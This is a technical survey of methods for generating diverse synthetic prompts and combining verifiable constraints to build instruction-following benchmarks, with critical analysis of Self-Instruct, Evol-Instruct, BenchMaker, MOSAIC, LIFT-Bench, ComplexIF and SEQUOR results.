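The simplest measures count words. The *type-token ratio* divides the number of different words by the total number of words. *Distinct-2* does the same for pairs of adjacent words. *Self-BLEU* measures how many of each text's short word sequences, or *n-grams*, also occur in the other texts, so a lower value means more variety. Here are the first two measures for two small sets of requests:

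| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | Write a notice about the broken lift | Write a notice about the broken lift |
| Request 2 | Tell residents that our elevator has failed | Write a poem about the broken lift |
| Request 3 | Let everyone know it's stairs only today | Write a complaint about the broken lift |
| Type-token ratio | 21 / 21 = 1.00 | 9 / 21 = 0.43 |
| Distinct-2 | 18 / 18 = 1.00 | 10 / 18 = 0.56 |

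Set A gets a perfect score even though its three requests are for the same thing, while set B, which covers three kinds of writing that call for different skills, scores about half as much. Both ratios also fall as texts get longer, because common words recur, so they are unreliable for comparing sets whose requests differ in length.

Embeddings help with Set A. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The average distance over all pairs can hide duplicates. If a test contains 50 copies of one request and 50 copies of another at a distance of 0.8, the average is 0.40. A test of 100 different requests, each 0.40 from every other, has the same average. The distance from each request to its nearest neighbour distinguishes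 the two tests, since it is 0 in the first and 0.40 in the second. Counting clusters of similar requests may be unreliable, because *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports that embeddings of synthetic maths problems did not form well-separated clusters.

A third approach starts from a *taxonomy*, a tree of categories such as "notice", "poem" and "complaint" under "short texts". Coverage is the share of categories at a given level that contain at least one request. This approach shows which categories are empty, but its results depend on the tree. Set B falls into three categories in a tree of text types but only one in a tree of topics. The tree may also be missing categories. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, had a model propose, criticise and revise taxonomies on six subjects for which experts had already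 written one. The resulting taxonomies contained about three quarters of the experts' categories, compared with about half when the model wrote them without those steps.

### Growing a pool and rejecting close matches

The best-known early method is Self-Instruct, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, designed to produce training data. They wrote 175 tasks by hand as the initial pool and then repeated these steps with GPT-3:

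1. Draw eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and, once there are some, two written by the model.
2. Show them to the model as examples and have it write new ones.
3. Discard any new instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to an instruction in the pool is 0.7 or more.
4. Add the rest to the pool.

Using different examples each time changes the distribution the model samples from, and the similarity rule removes close copies that the model still produces. The process yielded 52,445 instructions.

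ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For two texts of equal length, it is the length of that series divided by the length of either text. "Write a notice about the broken lift" and "Write a poem about the broken lift" share six of their seven words, which gives 0.86, so the rule rejects the second. "Tell residents that our elevator has failed" shares no words with the first, so it enters the pool. The rule would therefore keep all of Set A and only one request from Set B. It also allows a good deal of repetition in the kinds of task requested. Wang and colleagues found that the 20 most common main verbs, each paired with its four most common objects, accounted for 14% of all the instructions, or about 90 instructions for each of the 80 combinations.

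A fixed threshold accepts anything that is different enough. Some newer methods generate several candidates and choose the most different one. *VISA* (2026), which creates training data for models that follow instructions about images, compares each candidate's embedding with those of all accepted instructions and keeps the candidate whose nearest neighbour is farthest away. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) describes a more general version, which works with any measure D of a set's diversity. If E is the current set, the value of adding candidate c is

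D(E ∪ {c}) − D(E).

This method is easy to implement, but it inherits the faults of the chosen measure. If D counts distinct n-grams, the third request in Set A would score higher than the poem. Selecting for distance also favours requests that are unusual because they are flawed, so the method also filters out invalid items.

### Rewriting requests to make them harder

Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), also produces training data, but it mainly increases difficulty. It started from the 52,000 instructions of the Alpaca dataset, which another team had grown from 175 human-written tasks with the Self-Instruct method. In each of four rounds, a ChatGPT model rewrote every instruction using one of six operations, chosen at random:

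- add a constraint,
- deepen the question,
- replace general concepts with specific ones,
- require more steps of reasoning,
- add complicated input, such as a table or code,
- write a new and rarer instruction in the same domain.

The prompt for adding a constraint limits the rewriter to 10 to 20 extra words, so that difficulty rises gradually. Four rounds of rewriting produced 250,000 instructions.

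Only the last operation creates a new request, and even that one stays in the domain of the original. The other five make an existing request more elaborate. All 250,000 instructions descend from the same 175 tasks, and the number of seeds strongly affects variety. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* controls a dataset's diversity by changing the number of seed problems. With only one, every synthetic problem is a variant of it, and adding more makes the dataset more diverse.

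A test builder would have to change two parts of Evol-Instruct. First, the model invents constraints freely, so they come without verifiers. It is safer to use the method only for the request and take the constraints from the bank. Second, Evol-Instruct filters out a rewrite if the model's response to it contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, as a sign that the model struggled. This removes unhelpful examples from training data, but in a test it would remove prompts that the generator cannot handle and so raise the generator's score. The WizardLM team did not test its model on evolved instructions. Its "Evol-Instruct testset" consists of 218 instructions from people, collected from forums and other online sources.

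### Sampling attributes

The methods so far depend on the seeds for variety. The builder can instead decide in advance how requests should differ, by listing attributes such as domain, audience and purpose. A program draws a value for each attribute, perhaps "housing", "new tenants" and "to explain a rule", and the generator writes a request that fits. Ten values for each of three attributes give 1,000 combinations, and the program can draw them in equal numbers, including those the model would be unlikely to come up with.

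BenchMaker, which Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, built to generate tests, works this way, though its items are multiple-choice questions. A model generates the attributes and values, and a program assigns them to questions at random. In a second step, the generator writes five candidates and keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from that of the earlier questions in its prompt. Yuan and colleagues added these steps one at a time, with GPT-4o mini writing mathematics questions, and compared the results with MATH, a human-written benchmark:

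| Questions | Word variety | Distance in meaning | Knowledge diversity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 7.09 | 0.618 | 0.365 | 0.67 |
| + sampled attributes | 8.27 | 0.675 | 0.360 | 0.61 |
| + choice among five | 8.65 | 0.677 | 0.366 | 0.62 |
| Human-written (MATH) | 8.05 | 0.665 | 0.349 | 1.00 |

Word variety is the entropy of the word frequencies, which is high when a set's word use is spread over many words. Distance in meaning is the average distance between embeddings. *Knowledge diversity*, the most interesting column for a test builder, is the average share of models whose results differ between two questions. Yuan and colleagues measured it by having a group of models answer every question and recording which ones got it right. If two questions test the same ability, the same models should fail both. Faithfulness is an LLM judge's score for whether a question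 is well defined and has the correct answer, scaled so that MATH scores 1.

Sampling attributes made the questions more varied than the human ones in wording and meaning, but knowledge diversity barely changed. The new questions apparently tested the same abilities in different settings, and slightly more of them were faulty, perhaps because some attributes combined awkwardly. Later steps that repaired errors and raised the difficulty brought faithfulness to 0.93 and knowledge diversity to 0.40. Part of the increase in knowledge diversity may come from the difficulty itself, because two questions that every model answers correctly count as identical even if they are unrelated. The measure is still useful to test builders, who can run a few models on a draft test and check whether requests that look different also produce different patterns of failure.

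Davidson and colleagues' system, Simula, draws categories from taxonomies and has a model turn each combination into one or more descriptions of an item to write. Random combinations can be absurd (their example is a horror novel for toddlers), so they have a model specify which categories may occur together. Separate calls with identical requirements tend to produce similar descriptions, so when the researchers need many from one combination, they request several in the same call and keep a subset, or show the model its previous attempts.

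They tested the components separately with Gemini 2.5 Flash on subjects including school mathematics, law and computer security, measuring 1,000 items from each version. Using the deeper levels of the taxonomies, not just the broadest categories, was crucial for a high average distance across a dataset. Adding the intermediate descriptions increased the distance between close neighbours, and the two gains were largely additive. A final step in which the model criticised and filtered its output made no clear difference to diversity. The full system also covered more of the taxonomies than existing datasets did in almost every case, sometimes even when the existing data had greater embedding distances. The coverage result calls for some caution, because a model also generated the taxonomies, and a dataset built from a set of categories should cover them well.

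### Starting from a document

Web pages contain names, numbers and situations that a model would be unlikely to produce from an empty prompt. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this detail to create SynthQuestions, a training set of one million instructions. A model is given a document, describes a user who might have come across it and a reason for that user to ask for help, and then writes the user's request. For an abstract on detecting mutations in thyroid samples, the model described a researcher developing a diagnostic tool, who asks how to design one that avoids the weaknesses of existing tests.

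Zhu and colleagues took the examples in the model's prompt from a collection of 1.92 million conversations in seven datasets. They describe all seven as human-labelled, but their own statistics list one, UltraChat, as synthetic. They removed conversations that were incomplete or not in English, then grouped instructions whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.85 and kept one from each group. This left 690,000 instructions, so people's requests need deduplication too. The 29,000 that scored highest for difficulty and specificity became the pool of examples.

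SynthQuestions was compared with other datasets using MTLD, the average number of words before the ratio of distinct words to total words in a running text drops to a set level. MTLD is less sensitive to text length than the ratio itself. On samples of 10,000, SynthQuestions scored 77.2, the highest of the synthetic sets, while Alpaca scored 64.1 and Evol-Instruct 60.2. WildChat's real conversations scored 86.6, but two other collections of real conversations scored only about 60. Evol-Instruct was no more varied than Alpaca, the dataset it started from, which fits its method of deriving new requests from existing ones. The comparison is rough because the texts seem to include responses as well as requests, given that SynthQuestions averages 802 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn.

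Zhu and colleagues also removed the documents, users and motives, and had a larger model write new instructions directly from human examples. A model trained on 100,000 of these instructions won 10.6% to 10.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, compared with 15.6% when trained on the grounded instructions. Grounding therefore seems to help training, but this experiment does not show whether diversity is the reason.

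The variety of requests grows much more slowly than the number of documents used to generate them. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a system that matches documents to a collection of about 18 million instruction templates, such as a request for a summary of a given topic. The number of different templates in use grew roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24. At that rate, doubling the number of templates takes about 18 times as many documents. No template accounted for more than 0.09% of the instructions, so repetition was not a problem at that scale. Someone building a test of a few hundred prompts, however, would do better to choose documents from deliberately different sources than to collect more of them.

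### Reasoning about the examples first

In Self-Instruct, the model writes a new instruction directly from examples. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) adds explicit reasoning before the writing. For general requests, the model sees two human-written examples, lists what they have in common, makes a plan based on that list, and then writes a new request. Both examples come from the same category, out of eight that include business and programming, because mixing a story with a coding task can lead to unnatural results.

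Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct had an average win rate of 53.9% on two chat benchmarks when trained on requests from this method, compared with 47.4% when trained on requests generated without the reasoning and 46.8% when trained on human requests from WildChat. These figures measure how useful the requests are as training data, which can improve for reasons other than variety. Looking for common elements might even make the requests less varied, since each new request falls somewhere between two existing ones.

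Yu and colleagues also apply a filter that would make a test worse. They generate 32 requests from each pair of examples, collect several responses to each request, and score the responses with a *reward model*, a model trained to rate responses. They keep only the request whose worst response has the highest score. This removes confusing requests, but it also removes clear requests on which the responding model sometimes fails, which a test needs.

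### When variety changes the meaning

*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct comparison of ways to prompt for variety. Six generators, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received structured searches for used cars and wrote what a shopper might type. The study compared nine prompts: a plain one, one with a demographic profile, and every combination of one or more of a personality, a type of adjective and a sentence form, such as a question or a bare noun phrase. Each generator received the same searches under all nine prompts, so differences in topic cannot explain the results.

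The four prompts that specified a sentence form produced the most varied wording by both Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU. Prompts that added only personality, adjectives or both scored within 0.003 of the plain prompt on Distinct-2. The effect of specifying a sentence form depended on the generator. Opus and Gemini varied their wording much more, three others changed little, and Qwen3 became more repetitive, so a prompt that works with one generator needs checking again with another.

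Adding variety also made some queries lose the meaning of the original search. Ventirozos and colleagues trained small models to recover the search from a query, and examined 927 queries that all the models got wrong. A panel of three LLM judges decided that 37% of these no longer expressed the search. The share was 38% to 42% when the prompt specified a sentence form and 28% when it specified only a personality. Terse forms often dropped words such as "under" and "from", so that a maximum price became just a price. These rates apply only to the hardest queries, and they are probably too high, because when one of the researchers checked 100 cases, only 60% of those the panel had flagged were wrong.

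An instruction-following prompt would lose information in the same way if a terse rewrite turned "at most 40 words" into "40 words". A builder can avoid this by varying the requests first and adding the constraints afterwards.

### Adapting training methods to a test

Of the five main methods, only BenchMaker was designed for tests. The others can tolerate faults that a test cannot. One of the Self-Instruct researchers checked 200 of its tasks and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the tasks had a valid instruction, input and output. Wang and colleagues reasonably considered this good enough for training, since a model can still learn from a partly correct example. An instruction-following test can discard the outputs, because verifiers replace them. But 21% of the inputs did not suit their instructions, and each of those would cause a measurement error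 in a test.

Yuan and colleagues found faults in 6 of 80 BenchMaker questions, or 7.5%, and argue that this may not matter. If a share K of the items is faulty and two models do equally well on those items, the observed gap between the models is (1 − K) times the gap on the sound items, so their order stays the same. With K = 7.5%, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 9.25.

The argument holds only if the faults affect both models equally, which is doubtful if one of them wrote the test and shares its mistakes. It also applies only to the models' ranking, not their scores. If 7.5% of the prompts are impossible to satisfy, no model can score above 92.5%. On a test the size of IFEval, 7.5% would be about 41 prompts, nearly twice as many as the 22 that GPT-5 failed.

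Training and test data also need different proportions of each kind of request. A training set can contain whatever mixture improves the model, but a test score is an average, so the mixture determines how much each category counts. A builder should therefore set the number of requests in each category beforehand, generate them with whichever method suits that category, and report results by category. If a filter later removes more requests from one category than from another, the builder has to replace them, or the test will again favour the requests that the generating model writes most easily.

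## Combining requests and constraints at a chosen difficulty

Someone building a test from a constraint bank and a set of requests still has to decide which constraints go with which request, how many to use, and where to state them. These choices largely determine how hard the test is. They also affect whether anyone can later identify what made it hard, which requires comparing prompts that differ in only one respect.

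### Building one prompt

Suppose the generator has written a request for advice on mending a bicycle puncture. A program picks three constraint types from the bank and fills in the blanks:

| Part | Where it comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request | generator, given "cycling" and "beginner" | explain how to mend a puncture |
| Length range | program draws a lower limit and a width | 120 to 150 words |
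| Exact keyword count | generator suggests words, program picks one and draws a number | "valve", 2 |
| Forbidden character | no blank to fill | no commas |

The keyword needs more care than the numbers because a word from a fixed list, such as "caretaker", would force an odd sentence into advice about tyres. The pipeline behind LIFT-Bench has a model suggest keywords that suit the topic, and this example does the same. The program also checks the three constraint types for known conflicts and finds none. The constraints still affect one another a little, since a writer who can't use commas has to list the tools some other way.

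A model then writes the pieces into one message:

> I've got a puncture and I've never mended one before. How do I fix it? Please answer in 120 to 150 words, use the word "valve" exactly 2 times and don't use any commas.

The verifiers receive the same four values: 120, 150, "valve" and 2.

The builder can adjust the same request and constraints to make the prompt easier or harder. For example, the builder could drop two of the constraints, narrow the range to between 134 and 136 words, ban commas in only one part of the answer, or state the word limit several messages before the answer is due.

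### Adding one constraint at a time

The most direct way to control difficulty is to keep the request and lengthen its list of constraints. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses series of prompts built this way, with levels from one to five. For the puncture request, level 1 might set only the word range, level 2 would add the rule about "valve", and level 3 would also ban commas. Language models drafted some of the additions, and people checked all 820 prompts. All 13 models tested did much worse at higher levels. The best, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, passed about three levels in a row on average before failing.

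Because the request stays the same, a drop in performance between levels cannot come from a harder topic, but it can come from the particular constraint that was added. A model that fails at level 3 may be unable to handle three constraints, or it may just be bad at avoiding commas. Adding the constraints in a different order for different requests would separate these two explanations. Some of FollowBench's levels add background instead of a rule. For example, one level adds a small child in the house to a question about working from home, which changes what good advice is but adds nothing a program can count.

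All the constraints in a FollowBench prompt apply together. ComplexBench, a 2024 test with 1,150 instructions written by people, also arranges constraints in chains, where one step follows another, and selections, where a condition decides what the response must do. A chain might ask for a list of tools and then for instructions that use only those tools. A selection might be "If the hole is next to the valve, tell me to replace the tube. Otherwise, explain how to patch it." *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) classifies both IFEval and FollowBench as combining constraints only with "and".

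A selection needs a different scoring rule, in which the verifier determines which condition holds and checks only that branch. Multiplying the verdicts for both branches would fail nearly every response, because a good response follows only one. The three recent pipelines described next, MOSAIC, LIFT-Bench and ComplexIF, avoid this complication by requiring every constraint to hold. They vary the number of constraints, which part of the response each one covers, and when the user states it.

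### Crossing writing tasks with a list of constraints

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, assembled MOSAIC almost entirely by program:

1. They paired four writing tasks, such as a marketing email and an internal memo, with eight products, such as wireless earbuds and a savings account. This gives 32 pairings.
2. To each pairing they added between 1 and 20 constraints from a pool of 21. The program filled blanks such as the tone and the keywords with values that suit the product.
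3. For lists of up to three constraints they generated every possible order. For longer lists they shuffled each combination several times.
4. From the resulting 765,472 prompts they drew 4,000, balanced by task, product and length of list, with each constraint about equally common at every length.

The last step is necessary because the third produces very uneven numbers of prompts across list lengths. Lists of one, two and three constraints have 21 + 21 × 20 + 21 × 20 × 19 = 8,421 orderings. Multiplying by 32 pairings gives 269,472 prompts, more than a third of the total, from only three of the 20 list lengths.

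Most of the constraints concern form or style, so they can accompany any of the tasks. Programs check 13 of the constraints, and GPT-4o-mini judges the other eight. Both give graded scores, and a score of at least half marks counts as a pass. Purpura and colleagues also report "prompt accuracy", a constraint-level measure of the share of a prompt's constraints that the response meets.

They tested seven models in November 2025, none of which is recent now. Up to about six constraints, Qwen3 8B complied most often. Between 7 and 15 the results fluctuated, and above 15 nearly every model did worse. It is tempting to read this as a limit on how many instructions a model can keep in mind. But long lists also contain more awkward combinations. The chance that a list of k constraints includes any particular pair from the pool is

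k(k − 1) / (21 × 20).

The chance that a given pair of constraints appears in the same list is 0.5% for a list of two, 5% for a list of five and 90% for a list of 20. Some pairs in the pool are hard to reconcile, such as organising the body into two or three paragraphs and organising it into dashed lists. MOSAIC therefore can't show whether a model fails on long lists because of their length or because they contain more conflicts. A larger pool, or one without such pairs, would help.

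The results for position have a similar problem. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on later ones. For Claude and Gemini, compliance jumped at position 19 and fell abruptly at position 20. Position 20 exists only in lists of 20 constraints, so a late position always means a long list. That could explain part of the drop at late positions for the first group, but not the improvement for the second. The jump and fall may be partly noise, because the balanced sample has only about 200 lists of each length, which gives each model about 200 responses at position 20 and 400 at position 19. A cleaner test would compare positions within lists of the same length. Test builders who don't need to measure the effect of position can shuffle the constraints, so that the same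 one, such as "no commas", doesn't always come last.

Purpura and colleagues also looked for pairs of constraints that models tend to meet or miss together. Nearly every model had trouble combining required keywords with a target reading-ease score. The correlation between meeting the two constraints was −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral. This makes sense, because a required word may be long, and long words lower the score. Models also miss each constraint often enough for the correlation to be meaningful.

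The strongest correlation, 0.87, is much less informative. It links "clear purpose" and "unambiguous language" in DeepSeek-R1 8B, which met each constraint about 99.9% of the time. Each constraint appears in about 2,000 prompts, so the model failed each one only two or three times, and a couple of shared failures could produce the whole correlation. The same judge also evaluates both constraints and might fail a single vague response on both.

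The most useful result for choosing difficulty may be how much harder some constraints are than others. The two Llama models organised the body into dashed lists at least 97% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66% and DeepSeek-R1 8B only 7%, but all seven models almost always avoided contradictions. Three constraints of one kind can be much harder than ten of another, so the number of constraints alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

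### Attaching constraints to sections of a document

In MOSAIC, nearly all constraints apply to the whole response. LIFT-Bench, from October 2026, gives each constraint a *scope*, the part of the response it applies to. Suppose the puncture request asks for a guide with sections on finding the hole, patching the tube and refitting the tyre. The builder could ban commas in the first section, set a length for the second and require the word "valve" exactly twice in the third. Each section would then have one constraint, or a *constraint density* of 1. If all three constraints applied to the last section, its density would be 3, although the guide would still have three constraints in total.

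The pipeline works as follows:

1. A program takes a topic from Wikipedia's list of vital articles and draws a skeleton of headings. Short documents have four sections of text on average, and long ones have nine.
2. A language model turns the skeleton into an outline for that topic.
3. A separate generator for each constraint type proposes candidates for the sections. Some are verifiable, such as a language, a letter case or a keyword count. A judge decides the others, such as whether the section covers a given point.
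4. A program samples from these candidates, with limits on how many constraints a section gets and how many sections get any.
5. A template writes the prompt, with the outline first and then a bulleted list of constraints for each section.

The pipeline stores the results of the first three steps, so prompts with few constraints draw on the same topics, outlines and candidates as prompts with many. FollowBench also keeps the request fixed, but this pipeline can produce a new version at any density without anyone rewriting the prompt.

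*LIFT* describes trying to make the last step more natural by having a model rewrite the opening of the prompt. Sometimes the model obeyed the constraints it was supposed to pass on, and returned a request in capital letters, or in German with emoji. This can happen whenever a model writes constraints into a prompt. A template avoids the problem, but the resulting prompts look like a form.

There are ten splits, with 784 tasks in all. In this table, the constraint counts are the ranges from which the program draws for a section or, in the last two rows, for the whole response:

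| Split | Sections with constraints | Verifiable | Judged | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, few | up to 3 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 85 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| short, some | up to 5 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 85 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| short, many | up to 7 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 85 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| short, numerous | up to 7 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 85 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| long, few | up to 5 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 66 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
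| long, some | up to 7 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 66 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| long, many | up to 7 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 66 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| long, numerous | up to 7 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 66 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| whole response, some | – | 1–3 | 1–3 | 90 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| whole response, many | – | 1–5 | 1–5 | 90 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

A score here is a weighted share of the constraints met. In the sectioned splits, 10% of it depends on following the outline.

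Denser constraints lower weak models' scores more than strong models'. Between the lightest and the densest sectioned split, GPT-5.5 loses four points on short documents and seven on long ones, while GPT-5 nano loses 24 and 20. Scoped constraints can also show whether adding constraints elsewhere in a document affects a section whose own number of constraints stays the same. With each step from "few" to "numerous", section scores fall by only 0.4% for Kimi K3 but by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano therefore seems to have trouble with the prompt as a whole, even when the section itself is no harder.

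The last two rows are surprising. GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 across the sectioned splits but 0.71 across the whole-response splits, even though those have far fewer constraints. Claude Opus 4.8 also falls, from 0.90 to 0.72, and Kimi K3 falls from 0.95 to 0.84. GPT-5 nano rises from 0.59 to 0.71, probably because the denser documents have too many constraints for it to follow. It also scores 0.71 on the lightest short documents.

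The number of constraints doesn't explain the drop on whole-response tasks. *LIFT* repeated the comparison using only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, and all but one of the models compared still scored significantly lower on the whole-response ones. Density doesn't explain the drop either, at least as the pipeline counts it. The "short, many" and "whole response, some" splits both draw one to three constraints of each kind, but GPT-5.5 scores 0.98 on the first and 0.71 on the second. Adding constraints to the whole-response tasks also doesn't make them harder for GPT-5.5.

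*LIFT*'s conclusion that whole-response constraints are the hardest kind may be too general. Most of IFEval's constraints also apply to the whole response, and GPT-5 meets every constraint on about 96% of IFEval's prompts. IFEval has easier constraints and fewer per prompt, but if whole-response scope were hard in itself, GPT-5 ought to fail more often there. LIFT-Bench's whole-response prompts also lack the outline that its sectioned prompts have, and they state the constraints in running prose instead of bullets. A whole-response rule about letter case or language may also apply to headings that the model reasonably took to be exempt. *LIFT* doesn't report an experiment that changes only the scope, which could be done by keeping the outline and bullets and replacing "in this section" with "in the whole document".

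The outline score has little effect, since a model that met 71% of the other constraints and followed the outline perfectly would get 0.74. The judge is also an unlikely cause, because judges that read a whole document tend to accept too much, which would raise the whole-response scores.

Two features of the pipeline call for caution in using it elsewhere. First, the constraint generators run in parallel without access to one another's output, and no later step checks a task's constraints against each other, so each type of constraint has to avoid conflicts on its own. Second, larger outlines fail more often during generation. The pipeline lost 15% of the test topics for short documents and 34% for long ones, so the two sizes don't cover quite the same topics.

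### Spreading constraints over a conversation

People often add conditions as they go along. ComplexIF, from November 2026, imitates this. The program-checked half of the test is built in these steps:

1. A model strips the output conditions from an existing user request, leaving only the task.
2. A program draws one to three constraints from IFBench's types. Six of the types leave no room for anything else in the response, so they are never combined with others.
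3. A model playing the user plans between four and ten messages about the task. The plan covers only content, because a message asking for a table, say, might contradict a constraint.
4. A model writes the first constraint into the opening message and any others into later messages.
5. A strong model plays the assistant. Before each new message, the simulated user adapts the plan to the last reply, for example by pointing out that it missed the question.
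6. The pipeline keeps a task only if at least one of up to eight final responses meets every constraint.

The model being tested receives this finished conversation and writes only the final response. In a version of the puncture example, the user might ask for help and ban commas in the first message, require "valve" exactly twice in the third, and set the word range in the fifth. The sixth and last message could ask only for a friendlier version, but the response would still have to meet all three earlier constraints.

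The number of constraints and the number of messages are set separately, but the filter in the last step leaves the tasks unevenly spread across these settings. About 65% of the tasks left after this filter and some further exclusions had a single constraint. Xu and colleagues therefore selected a more even subset of 1,245 tasks, where 46% have one constraint and each conversation length has 177 or 178 tasks.

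The three pipelines now look like this:

| | MOSAIC | LIFT-Bench | ComplexIF, program-checked half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 4,000 | 784 | 1,245 |
| Constraints per prompt | 1 to 20 | up to 80 | 1 to 3 |
| Where they go | one list | sections, or the whole response | messages in a conversation |
| What stays the same as constraints increase | the mix of tasks and products | the topic and outline | the mix of conversation lengths, roughly |
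| Score | share of constraints met | weighted share of constraints met | share of prompts with every constraint met |

The last row makes scores hard to compare across tests. GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 on LIFT-Bench's sectioned tasks, but a model that independently met each of 20 constraints with that probability would meet all 20 only 44% of the time.

ComplexIF's average task-level pass rate falls from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three. The drop is proportionally similar for strong and weak models. Most keep about a third of their single-constraint rate, but the two Gemini models keep about half. In the half of the test scored with rubrics, pass rates also fall as the number of criteria rises, from 75.7% on tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% on those with 15 to 20, though there are only 24 tasks in the second group.

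Reasoning before answering helps a good deal. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, while going from the 4B to the 27B model without reasoning added only about seven points. The main comparison had reasoning on for the proprietary models and off for most of the open-weight ones, so it probably overstates the difference between the two groups.

### Why the drop is smaller than independence predicts

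If every model had the average single-constraint rate and constraints failed independently, models would pass 0.334² = 11.2% of tasks with two constraints and 0.334³ = 3.7% of those with three. They actually pass about twice and three times as many. The table shows how far two corrections close the gap, using the pass rates that Xu and colleagues report for each model:

| | Two constraints | Three constraints |
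|---|---|---|
| Average single-constraint rate, squared or cubed | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Each model's own single-constraint rate, squared or cubed, then averaged | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Each model's constraint-level rate on these same tasks, squared or cubed, then averaged | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Observed | 20.5% | 12.5% |

The second row accounts for differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passes 59.3% of single-constraint tasks and Qwen3 32B passes 16.4%. The squares of these rates are 35.2% and 2.7%, which average 18.9%, but the square of their average is only 14.3%. Averaging before squaring therefore makes the prediction too low. Across all 14 models, though, squaring first raises the prediction by only about one point.

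The third row uses the fact that models meet individual constraints more often in two- and three-constraint tasks (40.1% and 37.6%) than in single-constraint ones (33.4%). The filter is a likely reason. Suppose the strong model meets a hard constraint in 10% of its attempts. A task with only that constraint has a 57% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts and so staying in the test. If the task adds a constraint that the model meets half the time, the model meets both in 5% of attempts, and the task's chance of staying falls to 34%. If the hard constraint is replaced with an easy one that the model meets in 80% of attempts, the paired task has a 98% chance of staying. Larger combinations therefore lose more of their hard constraints. The later rebalancing may have changed the mixture again, so the filter's exact contribution to the increase can't be determined.

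This still leaves 3.3 points unexplained with two constraints and 6.3 with three. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison model by model and found gaps of 3.0 and 6.0 points. They attribute these gaps to shared difficulty, in which some tasks make all of their constraints hard to meet, so failures are concentrated in those tasks. Tasks do vary widely in difficulty, since of the 1,168 they analysed, 421 were solved by none of the 14 models and 46 by all of them. The filter may also contribute, because it removes combinations in which meeting one constraint interferes with meeting another.

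Xu and colleagues take the nearly flat constraint-level rate as evidence that individual constraints don't get harder when combined. The filter weakens that argument because the larger combinations may contain easier constraints, which could hide some interference between them. A FollowBench-style series would settle the question by removing one or two constraints from the three-constraint tasks and testing the same models again.

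### Longer conversations

ComplexIF's conversations have four to ten user messages, and within that range, length has no measurable effect on the share of models that solve a task. The estimated increase is 0.53 points per extra message, with a standard error of 0.46. Models also meet constraints from the first message as often as those from recent messages.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found a clear decline over 50 messages. They wrote 200 sets of user messages, each based on an invented person's day, and combined every set with several schedules of constraints. The constraints come from real chats, and include rules such as avoiding the word "and". A model under test writes all 50 replies, and a judge checks each reply against the constraints in force at that point. Since the schedules share the same user messages, differences between them come from the constraints:

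| Schedule | Average fall in accuracy from message 1 to message 50 |
|---|---|
| One constraint, stated at the start | 26% |
| Three constraints, stated at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% |
| Constraints added and replaced at random | 27% |

(The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the starting accuracy.)

The 63% overstates how much adding constraints gradually hurts accuracy, because it compares a first reply with one constraint to a last reply with three. The middle of the conversations provides better evidence. Once the third constraint is added, accuracy drops below that of conversations that had all three from the start. When a new constraint replaces an old one, accuracy returns to about its initial level and then falls faster than before. Conversation length therefore can't fully explain the decline, since the model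 follows a new constraint well even at message 41.

Some of the failures are errors by the judge. In a check by Canaverde and colleagues, it accepted 88.3% of the replies that another model had written to satisfy a constraint. If these errors are independent, a reply that meets three constraints will pass all three checks only 69% of the time. This lowers the scores of the three-constraint schedules at every message, but it doesn't explain a decline from one message to the next unless later replies are harder to judge.

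SEQUOR and ComplexIF conflict less than they seem to. If SEQUOR's 26% decline is in percentage points and is steady, it is about half a point per message, or three points over the six messages between ComplexIF's shortest and longest conversations. ComplexIF's results are precise enough to make a loss of more than about two points over that range unlikely, so the remaining disagreement is small.

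SEQUOR and ComplexIF also differ in who writes the earlier replies in the conversation, which could matter. In SEQUOR, the tested model writes them itself. Once it breaks a rule, such as avoiding the word "and", the conversation contains an example of the mistake, and the next reply may copy it. ComplexIF gives every model the same earlier replies, written by a strong model that often followed the rules. This makes comparisons fairer, because all models answer the same prompt, but it doesn't test whether a model repeats its own mistakes. A builder who wants to know how well an assistant follows instructions over a long session needs to let it write every reply in the session.

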